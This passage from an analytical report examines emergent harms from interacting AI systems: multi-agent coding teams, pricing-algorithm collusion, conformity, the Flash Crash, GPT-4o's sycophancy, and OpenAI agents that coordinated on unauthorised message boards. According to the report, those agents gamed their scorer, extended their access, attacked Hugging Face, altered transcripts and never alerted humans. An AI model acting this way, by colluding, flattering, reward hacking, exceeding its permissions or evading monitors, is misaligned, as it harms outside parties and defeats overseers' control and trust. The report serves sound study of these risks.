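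Much of the difference thus seems to come from what agents did after seeing a problem. Some treated it as someone else's job or explained it away. The adjustment is weaker evidence than it looks, because agents that gave more priority to catching cases might have both attempted more fixes and written more cautious programs. The model that read the transcripts also received each program's final score, which could have influenced its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

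The remedies provide better evidence because the researchers changed the team itself. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code, raised the score by 26 points. A safety document written by the manager before work began raised it by 15 points. The coders did not test more often, so the document apparently worked by making them more cautious. The two remedies together raised the score by 32 points, which put teams above the ordinary single agent. This combination was also the most reliable remedy in the news task, though it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6.

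Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers looked specifically for safety problems. Telling every coder to take personal responsibility for the safety of the whole did not reliably help either. This fits diffusion of responsibility, because agents who all receive the same instruction can each still assume that another will act. In the news task, however, testing, noticing and fixing consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore a good explanation of the sepsis results but a less certain one elsewhere.

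### Collusion, conformity and authority

Agents can also coordinate when they should compete. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a market in which three agents sold the same product, which cost 10 to make. In each of ten rounds, the seller with the lowest price won. They counted a run as collusion if prices rose over time or the winning price stayed at 15 or more.

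With basic instructions, this happened in one of five runs. It happened in none of five when the instructions also told sellers to value long-term returns, and in three of five when they added a patient, reward-seeking personality. These are too few runs to show that the personality mattered. If three of the ten runs in the last two sets were going to end in high prices whatever the instructions, all three would fall in the same set about one time in six. The sellers could also send each other messages, unlike the Q-learning programs described earlier, so high prices are less surprising here. As with those programs, high prices alone do not show that sellers were punishing anyone who undercut them.

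In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, seven agents relied on popular sources that repeated a false news story, and three checked specialist sources that corrected it. The summarising agent called the story true in six of ten runs. The researchers attribute this to conformity, but the majority also supplied most of the evidence, and the summarising agent might have made the same mistake alone.

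A second test separates the influences better. A moderator had to choose between two repairs for a faulty phone. When the moderator initially favoured the correct repair and seven of ten agents argued for the wrong one, it switched to the wrong repair in all four runs. When it initially favoured the wrong repair and seven agents argued for the correct one, it switched to the correct repair in three of four runs.

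In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) studied conformity on a larger scale, with nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. Each agent saw which opinions the others held before stating its own. Some groups moved to one opinion when they started evenly split, but stayed with the opposing opinion when a large majority held it at the start. This did not happen with every model or topic. For example, groups running on Google's Gemma 3 always came to prefer renewable energy to fossil fuels, however large the initial majority for fossil fuels.

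A single sentence about one agent's status had the most extreme effect. Huang and colleagues had five agents handle a medical case in turn. The second agent proposed the correct treatment, and the third, playing a biased senior doctor, proposed a wrong one. The last two agents chose the correct treatment in all ten runs. When their instructions described the third agent as highly experienced, they chose the wrong treatment in all ten, even though they were also told that authorities can be wrong.

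### Copies of one model in simple games

Each of these experiments simplifies its setting. Real drivers have more than two roads to choose from, and a hospital would test a sepsis program before using it on patients. The designers also built conflicts into the tasks by setting incompatible goals or budgets that were too small. That is a sensible way to expose a weakness, but it cannot show how often the weakness would cause harm in ordinary use.

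In the experiments by Ezaki, Flint and Srinivasan and their colleagues, all the agents in a group ran on the same model. This is the extreme case of algorithmic monoculture, and agents from several companies might behave less uniformly. Even agents that share a model would normally have different users, memories and instructions. Those differences might make their choices more varied, as the random numbers did for Sol, or have no effect, as with Haiku. Results from the mixed groups of people and agents suggest that variety can also shift a burden from one participant to another without removing it.

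Small changes in wording can also affect how a group behaves. In the road game, one rephrased warning produced the full jam, while another produced a partial jam with 83-minute trips. Results can also change over time when the wording stays the same. In two batches of an identical test, Luna agents chose the larger server in 27% and 52% of cases before seeing evidence that it worked. An operator who tested a group once could not be sure it would behave the same way a few weeks later.

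Thorough testing is also expensive. Running each of 74 scenarios from *Worse Together* once with a team of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. Paliskara and colleagues note that most researchers cannot yet afford such experiments.

### Who could fix the failures

In most of these cases, somebody could have prevented the harm. The sender of the daily traffic message could leave out the warning or send it to only a quarter of the drivers. A firm that organises nine agents into a team can name a safety lead and test the finished program. A law could require operators to take such precautions, if it covered the team as well as each agent. The experiments therefore give stronger support to the claim that a system can be unsafe even when its parts are safe than to the claim that rules for operators cannot deal with the resulting harm.

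Developers are often in a weaker position. They could train agents to pay more attention to experience on the slow road, or to vary their choices when a resource is limited. But they do not know how many copies will meet, what message those copies will receive or who will organise them. Some failures are also side effects of behaviour developers want. For example, the coders in the sepsis teams often stayed within their assigned tasks, which is usually desirable. Training agents to step in whenever they see a problem might produce more agents like those that stopped other users' jobs without asking.

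The remedies in *Worse Together* all relied on someone with authority over the shared resource or the agents using it. A laboratory can appoint a lead to manage its computing budget, and an ordering platform can block checkout until an agent has read its messages. But agents acting for unrelated people on a public road or in an open market may have no common operator.

Even an operator that runs all the agents may have little reason to act. In a scheduling experiment by Huang and colleagues, three agents needed a cheap computing slot that had room for only two of them. Any agent that finished a stage of work could move another to the front of the queue. When this was free, two of the agents tended to form an alliance and shut out the third. A fee of $80 per use made the alliance temporary, but to introduce the fee, the operator had to notice the problem and care about the excluded agent.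 In a market like the one with three sellers, the firms that could instruct their agents to compete would also be the ones profiting from high prices. Preventing the harm would probably fall to a regulator or to whoever runs the market.

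## Observational studies of AI systems in use

Simulations and experiments can show that pricing programs are able to keep prices high together. Researchers need records from real markets, where firms choose whether and when to use the software, to find out whether people pay more because of it. The most detailed evidence comes from petrol stations in Germany and rented flats in the United States.

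### Petrol stations in Germany

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change immediately to a public agency, so that drivers can compare prices on their phones. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these reports to study pricing software that became widely available in 2017.

The reports do not show which stations bought the software, so the researchers looked for the week in which each station's behaviour changed most abruptly on each of four measures: how many times a day it changed its price, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how strongly it responded to the price of crude oil and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if its most abrupt changes on at least two measures came within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017,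 according to *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023), a summary by two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov. In an earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) used three measures and counted about 30%. The list of adopters is therefore an informed guess, and some stations are probably in the wrong group.

Adopters might also have earned more than other stations even without the software, for example because good managers are quicker to buy it. To deal with this, Clark and Ershov predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters may subsidise software for all its stations for reasons that have little to do with conditions at any one of them. The brand's adoption share serves as an instrumental variable, which gives a fair estimate if it affects a station's margin (the gap between the retail and wholesale price) only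 through adoption. Using this method, they report that the software raised margins by about 15%.

Margins did not rise at stations with no competitor nearby, as they should have if the software helped just by forecasting demand better. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it. MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), which announced a talk Ershov gave after the study was published, gives this rise as 30%. The figure was higher in earlier accounts, at almost 40% in Clark and Ershov's summary and 38% for pairs of stations in the 2021 draft. The draft's figure equals 3.2 cents a litre, or €1.60 on a 50-litre tank.

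Margins increased only when the rival station also adopted pricing software, so a test of one station's software against prices set by people would have shown no increase. Of the real cases so far, this one best fits the definition of an emergent harm, provided that nobody set up the software to raise margins. The researchers knew of no direct evidence that any petrol brand or software firm had behaved anticompetitively.

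In the 2021 draft, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a market had adopted pricing programs. Assad and colleagues suggest that the programs needed this time to learn that undercutting does not pay. Stations in these markets became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Because the researchers identified adopters partly by their fast reactions, some increase in speed was bound to appear, but that would not explain why it appeared only for cuts.

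However, it is hard to see how the programs could have learned so quickly. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) notes that the German stations changed their prices about once an hour, while the programs that Calvano and colleagues simulated needed about a million rounds. At one round an hour, that would take about 114 years. Commercial programs train on past data before they set any prices, and may use more efficient methods, but their developers disclose little about how they work. The evidence also covers a short period. If two stations adopted the programs in mid-2017 and their margins began to rise a year later, the draft's data, which end in December 2018, include only about six months of higher margins.

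The main threat to the estimate is that a brand may change its pricing strategy when it introduces the software. If headquarters told its stations both to adopt the software and to stop starting price wars, the estimated effect of the software would include the effect of the instruction on price wars. Comparing these stations with isolated ones would not reveal the error, because that instruction would not affect a station without competitors.

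Friberg (2025), in *Pricing Algorithms*, had detailed data on which Swedish stations used which algorithm and when, so he did not have to guess. Only a handful of stations used AI between 2021 and 2023, and their margins were somewhat lower on average when they did, although they charged relatively more during the afternoon peak. This is compatible with the German result, because a German station that adopted alone did not gain either. Friberg also found that algorithms responded to a competitor's price cuts faster than people did, and most of the Swedish algorithms followed fixed rules. Software may therefore be able to discourage undercutting even if it does not learn.

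### Rents in the United States

American landlords often let management companies set rents, and many of these companies use software that recommends a rent for each type of flat. The largest supplier is RealPage, and managers reportedly accept 80–90% of its recommendations. Lawsuits, which a later section covers, accuse RealPage of helping landlords raise rents together. A rival explanation is that the software merely tracks demand better than people do.

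Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, set out what each explanation predicts for buildings that use the software:

| Comparison | If the software tracks demand | If the software coordinates rents |
|---|---|---|
| Users and non-users in a recession | Users have lower rents and fewer vacancies | Users have higher rents and more vacancies |
| Users and non-users in a boom | Users have higher rents and more vacancies | Users have higher rents and more vacancies |
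| Users in areas with many other users and in areas with few | Rents and occupancy differ in the same direction | Rents are higher and occupancy is lower where there are many users |

They tested these predictions with yearly rents and occupancy rates from 2005 to 2019 in 50 metropolitan areas. By 2019 the data covered 37,216 buildings with 7.2 million flats. To find out who used the software, they searched archived industry surveys, press releases and management companies' social media pages. Managers had adopted it in about a quarter of the buildings by 2019.

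In the recession of 2008–2010, buildings using the software charged less than similar buildings nearby and had fewer vacancies, which is strong evidence that the software tracks demand. During the recovery, they charged more and had more vacancies, which fits both explanations. They also had higher rents and lower occupancy in neighbourhoods where more buildings used the same software. Better tracking alone cannot produce that combination, though higher costs in those neighbourhoods could. But the share of buildings using a competing program had no significant effect, and rising local costs should have shown up whichever program was popular there.

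Calder-Wang and Kim modelled how tenants in ten cities choose between flats, to separate the effect of coordination on rents from that of costs. They then tested whether the observed rents fitted better with each landlord maximising its own profit or with all users of one program maximising their joint profit. Joint maximisation fitted better among users of the same program, but not across the two main programs. They estimated that coordination added an average of $25 a month to rents in 2019. They put the total at about $1.5 billion a year for the 4.2 million homes whose managers use the software, although $25 a month for that many homes comes to $1.26 billion.

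Calder-Wang and Kim use "coordination" to mean only that rents look as if landlords were maximising joint profits. They could not inspect the software, and one test did not support their interpretation. In December 2017, RealPage bought its main competitor, which gave it more than 95% of users. If shared software raises rents, the purchase should eventually have raised them further, but neither rents nor occupancy changed significantly in the following year. Calder-Wang and Kim give several reasons to think that the two programs continued to run separately, but they acknowledge that the result is also consistent with no coordination.

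### How large the rent effect is

The size of the effect depends largely on how easily tenants can go elsewhere. Economists measure this by elasticity, the percentage of demand a landlord loses by raising the rent 1%. In 2024, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated an elasticity of 4.79 for a typical building acting alone and 1.93 for all buildings acting together, which leaves tenants fewer alternatives. In the simplest model, the most profitable markup, as a share of the rent, is one divided by the elasticity, or 21% for a building acting alone and 52% for all of them together.

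The White House's Council of Economic Advisers, in *The cost of anticompetitive pricing algorithms in rental housing* (2024), found that nearly one in four flats in multifamily buildings used RealPage's software. To estimate the cost of coordination, the Council chose a point between the two elasticities according to how common the software was. If a quarter of the flats in a city used it, the elasticity would be

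4.79 − 0.25 × (4.79 − 1.93) = 4.08,

which gives a markup of about 24.5%. If costs stayed the same, rents would be almost 5% higher than without coordination.

By contrast, Doane, Froeb and colleagues, in *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*, put Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate at roughly 1.5% of the rent. The Council's method assumes that users coordinate and calculates what this would cost, so it is not independent evidence that they do. Its *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief The Anticompetitive Costs of Algorithmic Pricing* (2024) also concedes that the elasticities should vary with rent levels, but the method does not account for this. *Measuring Racial Disparities in Rent Growth Under Algorithmic Landlord Concentration* (2026) calls it a well-supported consensus that the software raises rents above competitive levels, but that seems premature when so much depends on one set of estimates.

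Doane and colleagues argue that landlords would gain little even if they coordinated successfully. Average occupancy in American apartment buildings was 94.3% in February 2026. When a landlord raises the rent, tenants who want to leave find few empty flats nearby, so neighbouring buildings already exert little competitive pressure. Better forecasts could even lower rents, because a landlord who is more certain about demand has less reason to keep a flat empty in the hope of a better offer.

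The point about full buildings plausibly explains a small effect. The forecasting argument fits the data less well because it predicts lower rents and fewer vacancies, while Calder-Wang and Kim found higher rents and more vacancies among users after 2013. Doane and colleagues base their conclusions on a theoretical model and computational experiments, and two of them have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases. A 1.5% increase is small only compared with the increases cartels usually impose, since $25 a month adds up to $300 a year for a household.

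Landlords' pooled data might also change rents without any coordination, because each landlord would know more about the market while still pursuing only its own profit. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, are developing a way to distinguish this effect from collusion. They work out the range of rents that any form of information sharing alone could produce, and treat rents beyond that range as a sign that landlords are keeping prices high by punishing those who undercut.

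If RealPage's software does raise rents, a rule for RealPage could probably stop it, because that one company writes the recommendations. The German case may be harder. Researchers could not observe whether competing petrol stations used the same program, and if they did not, a rule for any one supplier might not be enough.

### Shared mistakes in hiring

An employer can avoid the shared errors of algorithmic monoculture by choosing a different language model from its competitors only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* tested how different their mistakes are by comparing their answers to multiple-choice questions. It mainly measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. On a question with four options, two models that picked among the wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.

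The models' errors were correlated, and substantially more so when two models shared a developer or underlying architecture. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors. Using a second supplier may therefore offer less protection as models improve. However, some of this correlation may come from the questions, because good models may be more likely than poor ones to choose a wrong answer that is nearly right, even if they have no flaw in common.

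These figures do not directly measure what happens to job applicants. Two programs that both wrongly reject someone have necessarily given the same answer, so the relevant measure is how often they wrongly reject the same person. If each program wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants, 1% are rejected by both when the mistakes are independent, and 10% when both programs reject exactly the same people.

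To find out how often real employers all reject the same people, a researcher would need to follow applicants across employers. A single employer does not have the records to do this, but a vendor that serves many employers may. The researcher would also need a benchmark for how often this would happen by chance. If ten employers each rejected 80% of applicants independently, about 11% of people who applied to all ten would get no offer, because 0.8<sup>10</sup> is 0.107. A higher figure would not prove that shared software was the cause, since human recruiters would also tend to reject the same weak candidates. A better test would compare how often applicants of similar quality are rejected everywhere when employers share a tool and when they use different ones.

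### Traffic on side streets

Navigation apps may benefit their users while harming others. In October 2024, travellers in a mountainous part of Italy followed Google Maps to avoid queues on the main road and ended up in severe traffic jams in local villages. Such incidents show that the problem exists, but not how much harm the apps do overall.

In Route Fifty's *The Perfect Selfishness of Mapping Apps* (2018), Alexandre Bayen of the University of California, Berkeley, said that mapping apps clearly make traffic worse on local roads, but that nobody had determined whether they make it better or worse across a whole area. Google published a study of Salt Lake City in 2021, but outsiders cannot replicate it, and other research has produced contradictory results.

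Even a sound estimate of the overall effect would leave out part of the harm. Suppose an app saves 1,000 drivers three minutes each but delays 400 residents by five minutes each. Total travel time falls by 1,000 minutes, but the residents lose 2,000 minutes and get nothing in return. A city would need to measure delays on the side streets separately to detect that loss.

### Who adopts and who reacts

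Firms that adopt software usually differ from those that do not. In Calder-Wang and Kim's data, buildings that used rent-setting software tended to be newer and taller and to have more luxury amenities, and the twenty largest management companies all used it. The researchers therefore compared buildings of similar quality in the same metropolitan area. As a further check, they predicted adoption from how common the software was in other cities where the same management company operated. These steps make it less likely that building quality explains the results, but they do not rule out that companies buy the software when they have already decided to price more aggressively.

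Interference also affects comparisons between users and non-users, as it does the experiments on social media feeds. Suppose the software leads its users to raise rents by $60 a month. Their competitors can now charge more without losing tenants, and raise rents by $40. A researcher who compares the two groups will measure an effect of $20, although every tenant pays at least $40 more. Calder-Wang and Kim's model of tenants' choices is partly a way around this problem, but it replaces a simple comparison with assumptions about how people choose flats.

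The software's effects also depend on how people use it. In the laboratory experiment *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants chose whether to use a pricing algorithm and whether to keep control over its decisions. Algorithms that encouraged collusion when every firm used them could make prices more competitive when only some firms used them and people could overrule them. An estimate from German petrol stations, most of which reportedly let the software run without human intervention, may therefore not apply to a market where managers often change the recommended price.

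### Private records and missing traces

Assad and colleagues could study German petrol prices because the law made them public. Clark and Ershov note that the same law gives pricing programs data to train on and lets them monitor rivals perfectly. The law may therefore have contributed to the harm that Assad and colleagues measured.

Most markets have no such law. Calder-Wang and Kim had to rely on a commercial database that records rents once a year, which cannot show how landlords react to one another from week to week. They checked their list of adopters against figures that RealPage had chosen to disclose, which implied about 2.55 million flats in the 50 areas in 2019, close to the 2.42 million they had found. The match is reassuring about the list, but it does not show how the software calculates rents.

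These studies also cover only older software. The rent data end in 2019 and the German draft's data end in 2018, before firms could delegate pricing to agents running on large language models. Such agents might learn faster than the German programs seem to have done, or they might respond to instructions to compete, but researchers would need new data to find out.

Even complete records would not reveal some harms. If every German petrol station had adopted the software in the same week, researchers would have had no unaffected stations for comparison. Prices are also easier to observe than most effects. If a higher rent forces someone to live further from work, the database records the rent but not the longer journey. An applicant who gives up after a series of automatic rejections no longer appears in any employer's records, so researchers would have to find and ask that person to learn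 that they had given up.

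## Investigations of single events

After a conspicuous failure, investigators may obtain complete logs and interview the people involved, and can then reconstruct the event in detail. Records of rents or fuel prices offer less detail. They can show that prices rose after firms adopted a pricing program, but rarely which program reacted to which.

### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the price of the E-mini, a contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies, fell 5% in about five minutes and recovered over the next ten. During the recovery, hundreds of individual shares and funds briefly traded at absurd prices, some as low as a penny. This crash is an early, well-documented case of automated systems reacting to one another.

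*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues) quotes the official account by the American securities and futures regulators, the SEC and the CFTC. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shares against a fall. It used a program that was designed to sell 9% as many contracts as had been traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that the market was already under stress from worries about European debt.

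Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell rapidly and seldom hold much for long. They soon resold the contracts, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. For example, if 30,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 2,700 in the next. If traders pass the same contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 60,000, the program sells 5,400, although no new buyer has arrived. According to official figures in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts at the height of the crash but added only about 200 to their holdings.

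*Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010) reports the SEC and CFTC investigators' finding that buy orders waiting in the E-mini market fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to 15,000 by 2:40 p.m. and about 1,000 a few minutes later. Orders close to the current price, which traders could see, had remained stable for most of the afternoon, so a trader who watched only those orders would have had little warning that buyers at lower prices were disappearing.

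### A pause for everyone and pauses for some

At 2:45:28 the Chicago exchange that runs the E-mini market automatically halted trading for five seconds. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed none of them. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by then, and it sold the other 40,000 over the next few minutes as the price recovered. The fund's selling alone therefore cannot explain the fall.

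Share trading had no common pause. The market-wide circuit breakers did not trip, as Benzinga's *SEC Report* notes, but many firms had limits of their own. Traders told investigators that they had withdrawn because prices were moving too fast and they could not tell whether their data were wrong. Withdrawing was prudent for each firm, but together the withdrawals left the market with hardly any buyers. Procter & Gamble's shares were down 23%, and within a minute they were down 36%. Berman was struck that the whole market could not supply $25 million to buy them when they were down 23%. He compared the uncoordinated pauses to a stadium where half the crowd stands and half sits, so that many people cannot see.

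The five-second halt comes close to providing the evidence missing from the earlier cases, because it interrupted the connections between traders without changing any trader or program. But it happened only once, and low prices might have brought buyers back anyway. One part of the system, the fund's program, also arguably fell short of a reasonable standard, since the fund could have set it to stop selling below a certain price. In the share market, no single firm could have coordinated the pauses. The SEC later approved a trial rule that paused trading in a share if its price moved 10% within five minutes.

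### What remains disputed about the crash

Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini account on the day of the crash and the three days before it. They found that high-frequency traders responded to price movements the same way during the crash as on the earlier days. The combined net position of all short-term traders never exceeded about 6,000 contracts, so they were unlikely to absorb 75,000. This supports the view that programs behaving normally can contribute to an abnormal result. Berman similarly rejects the claims that high-frequency traders caused the crash and that they stabilise markets. However, the official report drew on an early version of Kirilenko and colleagues' study, so the two accounts are not independent.

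CME, the company that owns the Chicago exchange, objected that the fund's order was legitimate and made up only 1.3% of the day's volume, according to a copy of its statement posted by Misunderstood Finance (2010). That percentage understates the order's importance, because traders who pass contracts back and forth inflate the volume. By mid-afternoon, buy orders for fewer than 50,000 contracts were waiting, so the fund wanted to sell more than everyone else was offering to buy.

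Some of the harm may also have been intended. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large fake orders that helped push the E-mini down on the day of the crash, and he later pleaded guilty to this kind of manipulation. How much his orders contributed to the crash is disputed. If they did contribute, the crash resulted partly from misuse, which other traders' reactions made worse.

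### A chatbot that learned to flatter

Feedback can also pass through the training of a single AI model. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users excessively. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Many users complained, and VentureBeat (2025) reported that the model had supported delusions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

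Developers train a chatbot partly by scoring its answers and adjusting it to earn higher scores. OpenAI explained that the update had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and several other changes had each looked beneficial separately, but the company believed that together they had weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited flattery.

The update did well in OpenAI's usual pre-release tests, but none of them specifically measured flattery. The small number of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial was a poor safeguard because it relied on the same kind of approval that had distorted the training.

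The experiments by Cheng and colleagues, described earlier, left open whether training on users' preferences makes the next model more sycophantic. The GPT-4o episode suggests that it can, but the evidence is OpenAI's own early assessment, and outsiders cannot check how much users' ratings contributed compared with the other changes. It is also unclear how many users were harmed.

The case fits the definition of an emergent harm poorly, because a suitable test of the finished model could have revealed the flattery. It also limits the claim that rules for developers miss harms caused by feedback, because one company controlled the training and could reverse the update alone. A rule requiring developers to test for flattery before release would have covered the problem. OpenAI concluded that developers should test for such behaviour as they would for any safety risk, according to Constellation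 Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025).

Other cases could be harder to fix. If OpenAI had published the model for anyone to download, it could not have withdrawn every copy. The flattery was also crude enough that users complained. Milder flattery might have kept its high ratings, and a company that removed it might have lost users to a more flattering competitor. A rule that applied to every developer could still help with that problem.

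### Message boards among OpenAI's agents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI discovered that many AI agents it was training and testing had been coordinating through unauthorised message boards. The agents were supposed to work alone, but they had found a way to leave one another notes in a shared internal service. In July, hundreds of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

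The main accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and an outside investigation by two employees of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds details from OpenAI's longer technical report. Together they give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
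|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One agent left a note asking others for a missing file | |
| Late May | Agents continued to exchange messages | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board |
| 27 June | Agents were using the board to extend their access | Staff followed up an alert but let the evaluation continue |
| Early July | Heavy activity made the shared service crash | OpenAI rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board, and resumed testing |
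| 8 July | Agents started a new board | |
| 10–13 July | About 700 agents took part in the attack | Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out on 13 July |
| 16–21 July | Agents reached further into OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI traced it to its own tests |

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the July board. Many of these agents had tasks they could not solve as instructed. OpenAI calculated that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. The agents looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway, and that search led to the attack.

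The agents divided up the work, and some became coordinators. One coordinator sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Other agents gave up their own chance of success to run experiments for the group. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. But the agents also got in one another's way, and they shared a damaging false belief that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's version did not check this. Many agents already had an answer that would have passed, so the attack could not improve their scores.

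Agents also weakened one another's restraint. One agent hesitated to act against an outside company but continued after another posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access to data. Still, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack joined in.

Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, while others saw no easy way to reach a person or raised their concern on the board instead. This resembles the diffusion of responsibility in the sepsis experiment, but without comparable agents working alone, one cannot tell how much being in a group discouraged reporting.

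### Who could have stopped the agents

OpenAI ran all the agents and had several chances to stop them. One team had seen the board in May, but the people who dealt with the July crash did not know about it or did not grasp its importance. OpenAI's monitors, which read agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, were not running on these evaluations. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI apparently did not know its agents had attacked another company until Hugging Face disclosed the attack. As in the Dutch benefits scandal, information about the problem did not reach the people who could have acted on it.

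A rule for operators could therefore have applied here, if it required them to monitor the agents as a group and pass on warnings. The individual agents were also unsafe. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating, and that unauthorised communication had become more frequent during training. It believes this communication began as a side effect of teaching agents to work together on other tasks. The board made the consequences of these faults much larger, but better training might have prevented some of them.

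The two accounts differ on the motive for the attack. OpenAI says a primary motive was to look up solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think most agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They analyzed 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and judged that about 60% were mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% in solutions or other agents' records, though the two motives were often hard to separate.

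The outside investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, most of them close to ones the investigators had proposed in an earlier post, and OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover. The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, how well safeguards worked and how OpenAI responded. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although about 5% of the agents involved ran on the same model. They warn that it may have made errors they missed or described the agents too charitably. The agents had also made small alterations to about 7% of the transcripts. The messages support the broad sequence of events well, but the explanations of individual agents' reasoning are less certain.

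### Single cases and hindsight

A well-documented event can show that a mechanism operates outside a model. The Flash Crash shows that prudent decisions by separate firms can leave a market without buyers, and the message boards show that agents can organise themselves in ways their operator did not plan. Neither event shows how common such harms are, because investigators chose both for their bad outcomes and do not spend months reconstructing large automated sales that go smoothly.

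Finding similar cases can make it less plausible that an event was a freak accident. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) describes 18,000 messages on a German wiki, posted under 3,700 names by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. According to Steptoe, tests by the UK's AI Security Institute led to a similar board, used mostly by an Anthropic model. To estimate how often agents create such boards, researchers would also need to know how many comparable groups never did.

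Knowing the outcome also makes earlier warnings look clearer than they were. Axios quotes OpenAI's technical report as saying that, with hindsight, some signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the company's summary says they "should" have. The stronger claim requires evidence about what staff knew at the time. If they received 500 similar alerts a month and only one preceded a serious breach, stopping an evaluation after every alert would have meant 499 unnecessary interruptions. If they received only two such alerts a month, continuing the evaluation would be much harder to defend. The frequency of false alarms also matters for the testers who found GPT-4o slightly off, since testers may often say this about models that turn out to be harmless.

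Remedies can look better in hindsight too. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it had improved its monitoring for the investigation using what it learned about this incident. A fairer test would use a different incident, mixed in with ordinary activity, and count the false alarms.

A plausible first explanation can also be wrong. Twelve days after the Flash Crash, regulators suspected that differences in exchanges' trading rules and a breakdown in order routing between exchanges had played a part. Berman recalls that investigators expected traders to confirm this, but the traders said these problems had not generally stopped them from trading. The share-market data, which took three months to assemble, showed that the shortage of buyers there had followed the one in the E-mini market. If the regulators had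 settled for their first explanation, they might have fixed order routing and left the uncoordinated pauses in place.

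## Incident databases and expert surveys

Incident databases collect short reports of many events, so they seem better suited than investigations of single events to showing how often harms occur. But the number of recorded incidents depends partly on what journalists choose to report, and many emergent harms do not occur as distinct incidents. Experts can estimate how likely those harms are, but nobody can yet check most of their estimates against recorded data.

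### How an event becomes an entry

The AI Incident Database is a nonprofit project that has collected press reports of harms and near misses involving AI since November 2020. By October 2025 it contained more than 1,200 incidents, 279 of them added that year (Hoffmann, *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, 2025). An entry may describe a single event or a pattern that a journalist pieced together from many events, so the number of entries is not the number of harms.

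Researchers then code the entries, sorting them into categories they can count. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Hoffmann works, reconstructs a "chain of harm" from when someone starts using a system to when someone suffers. A case counts as AI harm only if the system's behaviour is directly linked to the damage.

This sensibly excludes accidents in which an AI system was merely present, but it also makes emergent harms harder to record. In the German petrol study, for example, no driver could have shown that pricing software had made a particular litre more expensive, and a journalist would have had no single event to report. The researchers detected the effect only by comparing many stations over several years.

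### Six mechanisms of harm

Hoffmann derived six mechanisms from more than 200 incidents and tested them on a random sample of 200. The first three in this table involve an intention to harm, and the others do not:

| Mechanism | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | A developer builds a system for a harmful purpose | Apps that make fake nude images |
| Misuse | A user does harm against the developer's intentions | Hateful messages in celebrities' cloned voices |
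| Attack | Someone attacks an AI system | Prompts that get a chatbot to break its rules |
| AI failure | A system makes errors, breaks down or is biased | An Arkansas algorithm that miscalculated care hours for more than 19% of recipients |
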